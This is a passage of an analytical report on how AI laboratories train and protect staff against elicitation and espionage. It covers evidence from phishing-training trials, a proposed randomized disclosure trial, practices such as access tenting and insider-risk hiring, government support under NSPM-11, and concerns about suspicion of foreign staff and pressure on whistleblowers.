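These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that each session restores the full benefit. In his article for CREST, Bullée warns that repeating the same message can be useless or even harmful, and recommends regular training with fresh material. Training people shortly before they need it is cheaper. For example, a laboratory could spend ten minutes rehearsing likely questions with researchers the day before they leave for a conference. Even if the benefit lasted only a week, it would cover most conferences.

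### Whether phishing results apply to conversation

Elicitation training will probably disappoint in the same way as phishing training. Both ask busy people to notice something rare while they are thinking about something else. Employees who close a training page after ten seconds are unlikely to read a leaflet on elicitation more closely. Those who answer a quiz correctly but still click on a phishing link could also know what bracketing is and still tell a stranger that the number is "at the high end".

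Conversation may be even harder to defend against than email. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, writing about telephone scams, argue that people in a live conversation feel pressed to answer quickly and lack the time to think that an email allows. There is also no sender's address to inspect. A caller can adapt to the target, and even slight tailoring helps an attacker. In an experiment with 593 people in Bullée's thesis, 28.9% gave personal information in response to a phishing email with a one-sentence personalised opening, compared with 19.3% for a generic one. That difference is several times what the hospital gained from eight months of training.

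But a conversation usually gives people several chances to stop, whereas clicking on a phishing link takes only an instant. An engineer who has said too much about one experiment can still decline to discuss the next. Training that only made people a little slower to elaborate might therefore prevent a good deal of information from leaking, even if it never helped them identify a spy.

The most important difference is that phishing training depends on detection. Employees can't refuse all email, so they have to tell false messages from genuine ones. Researchers can answer questions about an unpublished method the same way whoever asks, as long as they know which subjects are off limits and have a reply ready. This habit may be easier to teach than suspicion, and it doesn't require them to remember a rare threat at the right moment.

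The office experiments lend this some support, since a short warning greatly changed what people did when a stranger stood in front of them. Junger's study of shoppers is evidence against it, because the warning had no effect even though the shoppers were also face to face with a stranger.

On balance, the phishing trials are strong evidence against relying on a yearly online module about elicitation, because it would closely resemble the training they tested. They are weak evidence about rehearsed answers, which they did not test. The hospital trial does not prove that elicitation training is useless, nor does the key experiment prove that it works.

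### Missing evaluations from defence and intelligence

Defence and intelligence agencies have the most experience of elicitation. They have trained people against it for decades, and they could compare trained with untrained staff more easily than a university could. No agency appears to have published such a comparison that measured whether staff disclosed information. The US Defense Department has a centre for personnel security research, PERSEREC, that would be a natural place for such a study.

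Some of these results may be classified, since an agency might not want to reveal that, say, a quarter of its trained staff still gave away information. It is also possible that nobody has checked whether the training works, as GAO found at the weapons laboratories in 1997.

Evaluating training by how many suspicious contacts staff report would be easier, and somewhat useful. A contractor could train half of its sites in January and the other half in July, then compare how many contacts each half reported in between. This would show whether training makes people more alert, but not whether it makes them disclose less. Agencies that record only course attendance or quiz scores don't know whether training has either effect.

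### A trial that would settle more of the question

The obvious way to measure disclosure is to give people secrets that don't matter and see who reveals them. One or more AI laboratories could invite employees to join a study of information security. Volunteers would agree that undercover researchers might approach them at some point over the next eight months and record the conversation. They would not know when, how or under what pretext.

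Each volunteer would then join a small invented project for a few hours and learn ten facts about it, such as its code name, the number of chips it had used and a method that had failed. Each person's version of the facts would differ slightly, so that a leaked fact could be traced to its source even if a colleague had passed it on. The facts would have to be interesting enough for a researcher to want to talk about them, but worthless to a competitor.

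The researchers would divide the volunteers at random into three groups. One would receive no training until the study ended. A second would receive only a short reminder that people might ask about the project, because Lain's later trial suggests that a reminder may work as well as a lesson. The third would spend two hours practising with an actor who flatters them, makes deliberate mistakes and asks the same thing in several ways. Assigning whole teams would be better than assigning individuals, because people who practise with the actor will tell their colleagues about it.

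Undercover testers would approach volunteers about one month after the training and again at about six months, posing, for example, as a recruiter on the phone or a stranger at a conference. The testers would not know who had received training, and they would need a strict rule to stop and change the subject if a volunteer began to talk about real work. The researchers would tell volunteers what had happened only after the second approach. A quarter of each group would receive only the six-month approach, in case the first approach taught people to expect another.

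The main outcome would be the share of volunteers who disclosed at least one of the planted facts. The researchers should also record how many facts each person disclosed, how much each person believed they had revealed, and how many people reported the approach within a day. Some of the callers should ask only about published work. If trained employees refused to discuss that too, the training would have a drawback that could not be seen by counting disclosures.

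The number of people the trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to find. The table is for a trial that compares two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Disclose without training | Disclose with training | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | About 80 |
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
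| 13.8% | 12.0% (as in the hospital trial) | About 6,000 |

Assigning whole teams would increase these numbers, because colleagues tend to behave alike. With teams of eight and a modest similarity within them (a correlation of 0.05), each group would need 35% more people, or about 270 instead of 200. Some volunteers would also leave the company before the six months ended. A large laboratory could run a trial of this size, as could several smaller ones together. A trial large enough to detect an effect as small as the hospital's would not be feasible, but a laboratory would be unlikely to want to spend two hours of every researcher's time for so small an effect.

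The volunteers would know that someone might approach them, which would make them more careful than usual, though probably less so after several months. They might also guard an invented secret less closely than a real one, or take less pride in it and so be less tempted to show it off. These problems would affect all three groups, so the comparison between them would be more trustworthy than any one group's disclosure rate.

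The employer should see only the totals for each group. UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their results would not affect their jobs, and an AI laboratory would need to promise the same, since few people would volunteer for a test that could get them dismissed. Such a test is easier to run than it sounds. At a university, Bullée and colleagues sent 31 strangers to the offices of 118 people to ask for their keys.

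## What AI laboratories teach and require of their staff

Much of what outsiders know about elicitation training at AI laboratories comes from people who described it to newspapers. The October 2026 Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried gives the most detail about OpenAI's sessions. The December New York Times investigation that told the story of the Google engineer at the gym describes newer advice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These accounts cover what the companies tell their staff but give no results, such as how many employees disclosed something in a test before and after a session.

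### What the training contains

OpenAI warns employees that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. It illustrates seduction with a story about a US diplomat in Russia. A foreign espionage operation sent a blond woman to his hotel room with champagne. When he declined, it sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man.

The one useful lesson in the story is that refusing once may not end an approach. But few spies are likely to be so obvious, and an employee who expects champagne at the hotel door may not suspect someone who claims to share a hobby. OpenAI's playground scenario is better preparation because the stranger starts with small talk and keeps coming back.

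Some of OpenAI's rules don't require employees to spot a spy. The company tells them not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after use in case an outsider has recruited kitchen or cleaning staff. According to Mint, it repeats these rules often, including on Slack. Frequent reminders make sense because the benefit of a warning seemed to fade quickly in the Dutch telephone experiment.

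These rules are easy to follow, but they mostly protect against people who watch or overhear staff, and none of them helps once a stranger has started asking questions. Leaving a company hoodie at home makes it harder for a stranger in a cafe to pick out an OpenAI employee, but it doesn't stop someone who has already found that employee on LinkedIn.

IANS reports that the 2026 advice at the three companies ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*, Key4biz's summary of the same investigation, describes the first piece of advice more mildly, as taking care in conversations with strangers. The milder version would still let researchers discuss published work with anyone at a conference, which they would get little out of if they avoided all strangers.

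Of the advice in these reports, the advice about hotel bars comes closest to a defence against divide and conquer. Having a colleague there would help even if neither employee suspected anything.

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, has suggested warning signs that apply more directly to conversation. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) lists them as a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. O'Neill was talking about executives, but researchers could use the same list. It will produce some false alarms, since some people, such as recruiters, have honest reasons to be discreet.

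### How this compares with official advice on visitors

DCSA's advice is built around planned visits to a company, while the laboratories' training mostly covers chance meetings elsewhere. The laboratories' offices also have some relevant controls. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting on the offices of OpenAI and Meta. The table compares these controls and the training with the main countermeasures in DCSA's material.

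| DCSA's advice | Closest reported practice at an AI laboratory |
|---|---|
| Brief staff on what they can discuss | OpenAI restricts who can discuss some projects |
| Prepare standard answers | None reported |
| Vet visitors in advance | Meta makes its own senior executives get approval before entering its laboratory; nothing reported about outsiders |
| Escort visitors | None reported |
| Check the route for anything sensitive | OpenAI staff wipe whiteboards, and its public and private meeting rooms are in separate areas |
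| Debrief hosts and escorts afterwards | None reported |
| Report suspicious contacts | Google's security team followed up the engineer's report |

A laboratory may have a measure that is listed as "None reported." Escorts and visitor badges are so common in large companies that a journalist would have little reason to mention them. The lack of reports about standard answers is slightly stronger evidence that OpenAI doesn't teach them, because the people who described its training remembered details as small as whiteboards and logos, and might well have mentioned rehearsing replies. Still, this is a guess based on a handful of anonymous accounts.

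If laboratories leave out standard answers, they omit the part of DCSA's advice that would transfer most easily, because an employee can use a prepared answer at a playground or in a bar. The playground scenario, as reported, teaches employees that the stranger may be a spy. It would be more useful if it also gave them an answer suited to a stranger who is probably harmless.

Meta's rule applies even to people the company already trusts. Its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. A receptionist who has turned away a vice-president should find it easier to refuse an extra guest in a customer's delegation. The switched-visitor technique relies on hosts being too polite to refuse such a guest.

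Debriefs would suit conferences as well as visits. A laboratory that sent 12 researchers to the same event could ask each afterwards which unpublished subjects strangers had raised, and compare their answers.

### Limiting who knows a secret

OpenAI limits what employees could leak by restricting what they learn, a practice it calls "tenting". Employees have to be admitted to a project before they can see its code and data or discuss it with the people working on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, which the team could discuss only with colleagues who had access.

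To see why this helps against peppering, suppose again that a visitor questions everyone who knows a secret, and that each person independently has a 10% chance of disclosing it, or 5% after training.

| People who know the secret | Chance of a disclosure, untrained | Chance of a disclosure, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Eight | 57% | 34% |
| Four | 34% | 19% |
| Two | 19% | 10% |

Telling half as many people reduces the risk about as much as training that halves everyone's chance of disclosing. The effect also doesn't wear off after a month, although people who leave a project take what they know with them. The two measures work well together. The risk is 10% with two trained people, compared with 57% with eight untrained ones. In practice, the gain would be smaller if the people still told were the most senior, because outsiders would most want to meet them.

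Tenting made collaboration between teams harder and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), another summary of Financial Times reporting. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that OpenAI later began giving more people access to only the parts they needed.

The change to narrower access probably improved security as well as convenience. When access is all or nothing, a manager who wants an engineer's help with one component has to let the engineer see the whole project. Narrower access takes more administration, because somebody has to decide who needs access to what and remove people when their part is finished.

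SiliconANGLE says OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tenting would not stop distillation, because anyone with access to the finished product can collect its answers. The timing of the changes is therefore weak evidence that anyone had been drawing secrets out of OpenAI's researchers.

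By November 2026 OpenAI had also installed turnstiles and walled off "tented spaces" in its offices, according to Constantin. Physical barriers stop people from overhearing a project team or reading its screens, which matters in an office where staff may have friends on other projects. At a party, the protection comes instead from most guests knowing nothing about the project. But an employee who says "I can't talk about that one" reveals that they probably have access. The reply would reveal less if everyone at the company used it about every unannounced project, including those they knew nothing about.

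### Vetting and insider-risk teams

Checks before hiring mainly defend against spies who apply for jobs. Anthropic told investors in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. An identity check can catch these applicants before they learn anything.

But Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. A check on the first day can't detect that. Aviv Nahum, whose company Above Security sells software for detecting insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal that the traditional approach of verifying someone's identity and then trusting what they do can miss threats that develop over time. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Anthropic's warning supports his point.

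Continuous monitoring can detect unusual downloads, but it does little against elicitation, because a loyal employee with a clean background can say too much over dinner without leaving any record on the company's systems.

Job advertisements give a rough idea of what the laboratories' security teams look for. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese-language article, describes OpenAI's search for a senior global security investigator. Applicants need at least eight years' experience, a US security clearance and skill with software that collects security logs, detects sensitive data leaving the network and flags unusual behaviour. The base salary is $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000.

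The new investigator would search for threats before they cause harm, using access records, digital forensics and interviews, and would work with the personnel, legal and IT departments. Most of this work concerns theft and intrusion. Of the three methods, interviews are the most likely to reveal elicitation, but only if the investigator asks about conversations outside the office.

Anthropic is recruiting one person to join its internal-risk staff, who conduct sensitive interviews with employees, and a threat-intelligence engineer to track hacking groups and analyse malware and phishing sites. Unless the two share information, the engineer may never hear about an employee's strange conversation at a conference. They have good reason to share it, because a hacking group that fails to get in by email may send a person instead.

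Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data, counted 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Ma reports that OpenAI's hires rose from nine to 22 over the last year, and that Nvidia made 16. These numbers are good evidence that the companies are more worried, or at least spending more. They don't show how many spies there are, and the laboratories were also growing quickly.

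Stolen documents can make elicitation easier, so the technical posts matter here too. Huxiu reports that a security test of a third-party system connected to Anthropic reached meeting minutes and pay information in 12 hours. Someone who had read those minutes could sound much like a colleague by mentioning a project's name and last week's argument about it.

### Reporting without blame

Google's reporting channel worked after the gym approach because the security team told the engineer what it had concluded. This step is easy to neglect, but people who hear nothing back after a report may not bother to send another.

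His report was easy to make, however, because he had apparently given nothing away. An employee who suspects they said too much has to admit a mistake to people who may be able to get them dismissed. OpenAI's investigator works closely with the personnel and legal departments, which is sensible in a theft case but could discourage someone who wants advice about a careless remark.

Under a no-fault rule, the company would promise not to punish staff for accidental disclosures they report promptly. The rule wouldn't cover selling documents or lying about what happened. The company couldn't discipline some careless people, but it would learn about disclosures while it could still warn colleagues.

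As an invented example, suppose ten employees accidentally disclose confidential information in a year. If fear of punishment means that only two report it, the security team can respond to two leaks and discipline the two employees who were honest about them. If eight report it under a no-fault rule, the team can respond to eight. Punishing those two seems to do more harm than good unless it makes everyone else much more careful.

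Reporting a suspicious question should take a minute or two. A researcher leaving a conference might write "Someone from a consulting firm asked twice about our data mix. I said it was unpublished," but would probably put off a 30-question form until it no longer seemed worth doing.

Reporting is hardest when the person at risk is an executive. O'Neill says companies should give others a way to intervene when an executive won't listen, because the executive may already be emotionally invested in the relationship by the time a security officer raises concerns. Huxiu notes that security teams have no veto over executives, and says about 90% of companies ignore the risk of an executive being compromised. That percentage is hard to check, but Nvidia's new reporting line has the same weakness, because its security officer answers to the chief executive.

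### Help from the US government

Laboratories want government help mainly because they can check a job applicant's degree but not any classified files on the applicant. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that companies at this level can withstand conventional cyberattacks but are vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

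According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. The rating mainly concerns hackers stealing model weights, so a laboratory could rise to level four without its researchers becoming more discreet. Anthropic responded that defending against states needed more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities.

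President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, is meant to provide some of that cooperation. It directs the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Checking visitors' names would be a natural addition to the promised help with vetting staff, but the summaries of the memorandum don't mention it.

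The same memorandum gives companies a reason to be wary. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies, including companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

Anthropic refused to let its systems be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and the defence secretary designated it a "supply chain risk", according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. By June Anthropic had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation.

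A company in such a dispute might hesitate to give the government a list of its researchers and its worries about them. Employees might hesitate too, especially foreign nationals who need a visa. Clear limits on what agencies could do with the information would make their help easier to accept.

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force is less direct support. The department announced it on 5 November 2026, a week after the New York Times first reported an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a customer's executive. The task force was not a response to that report, because the memorandum that created it is dated 13 October. ExecutiveGov traces it to an executive order of 29 September and says it absorbed an AI task force the department had set up in January.

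The task force's six tasks concern the department's own work, such as setting enforcement priorities and keeping investigations from interfering with each other. None involves briefing researchers or receiving reports of odd conversations. The most relevant is probably guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures. National Law Review advises companies to prepare by reviewing the controls on their technology and improving how they escalate and document incidents. This advice could prompt a laboratory to write down its reporting procedure, which would be useful whatever the task force does later.

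Lawyers and officials have different expectations about whether the task force will slow investigations. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before opening an AI investigation and again before bringing charges. According to National Law Review, this will tend to slow investigations. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memorandum, the process should not delay cases and prosecutors can skip it in emergencies. Nobody can judge yet, because the task force still has to design the process.

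Laboratories and government agencies are also competing for the same security staff. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent" and that demand exceeded supply. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Such hires bring experience that a young company lacks, but if many officers leave government, fewer will remain to give the help that NSPM-11 promises.

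### Suspicion of foreign staff

Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Some Trump administration officials see employing Chinese nationals as a security weakness and allege that some of them share secrets with Beijing. The concern has some basis, since Yanjun Xu generally chose engineers with connections to China, and a government can threaten employees' relatives who live under its control.

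Nationality is nevertheless a poor way to find spies. If a laboratory had 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them from one country, and four of its five spies came from that country, treating all 1,000 as suspects would mean wrongly suspecting 996 people and still missing the fifth spy. The investigation that IANS summarises also found threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors, so a company that watches only its Chinese employees ignores several other likely threats.

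Suspicion can also discourage the reports that the company most needs. Outsiders are more likely to approach an engineer with family in China, and that engineer will be less willing to report the approach if colleagues already doubt their loyalty. Rules that apply to everyone avoid this problem. For example, a project can be closed to anyone who doesn't need access, wherever they were born. For employees whose relatives come under pressure, an offer of legal and practical help would do more good than closer surveillance.

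OpenAI's explanation for wiping whiteboards has the same fault to a lesser degree, because it singles out cleaners and kitchen staff. A better reason for the same rule would be that most people who walk past a whiteboard, including most researchers, don't need to know what is on it.

### Keeping single men at home

Some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad, according to IANS. Neither summary of the investigation mentions a company adopting the idea. Supporters could argue that honey traps are a real danger at such events and that avoiding one is worth missing a conference.

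Barring staff from foreign travel because of their sex or marital status would be a bad rule even if the danger is as serious as its supporters think. Married employees can have affairs too, and they may be easier to blackmail because they have more to hide. The approach to the Google engineer took place in New York, so a ban on foreign travel would not have prevented it. California law also generally prohibits employers from discriminating by sex or marital status. Presenting work at conferences can help a researcher's career. Sending people in pairs and briefing everyone just before they leave would protect more staff without excluding anyone.

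### Less scientific exchange

China's measures go further than any reported at an American laboratory. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States because they feared that travellers would disclose confidential information, and that the US might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met.

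The second part is a debrief much like the one DCSA recommends, and a company could copy it without discouraging anyone from travelling. Keeping researchers at home has far greater drawbacks, because they stop hearing about other people's results and the most talented may prefer to work somewhere that lets them attend conferences. It also would not prevent disclosures to a neighbour or an old friend.

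Restrictions inside a company have a similar drawback. ProtoThema notes that stricter access controls and tighter handling of research data could slow development while the laboratories are racing each other. Slower development is a loss to the company, though some outsiders would welcome it.

If a company doesn't clearly separate public information from secret information, staff may refuse to talk about anything, including published methods and safety problems that other laboratories urgently need to know about. A short list of what is already public would let them speak freely about the subjects on it.

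### Pressure on whistleblowers

Training that teaches staff to distrust outsiders could also make them afraid to talk to a regulator or a journalist. Leak investigations can increase that fear. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation. An employee who hears about the dismissals may not know how the company distinguishes a leak from a legitimate warning.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. California has since passed SB 53, which protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report serious risks to the authorities.

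Companies can fairly answer part of this objection. Someone who gives a training method to a competitor isn't a whistleblower, and a laboratory has to be able to investigate that. But the people investigating leaks shouldn't also decide whether a safety complaint was justified, because the complaint may embarrass the managers they report to. The training could state which regulators employees may contact without asking permission. This would take one slide and would also make it harder for an elicitor to pose as a regulator, since employees would know which office to call to check.
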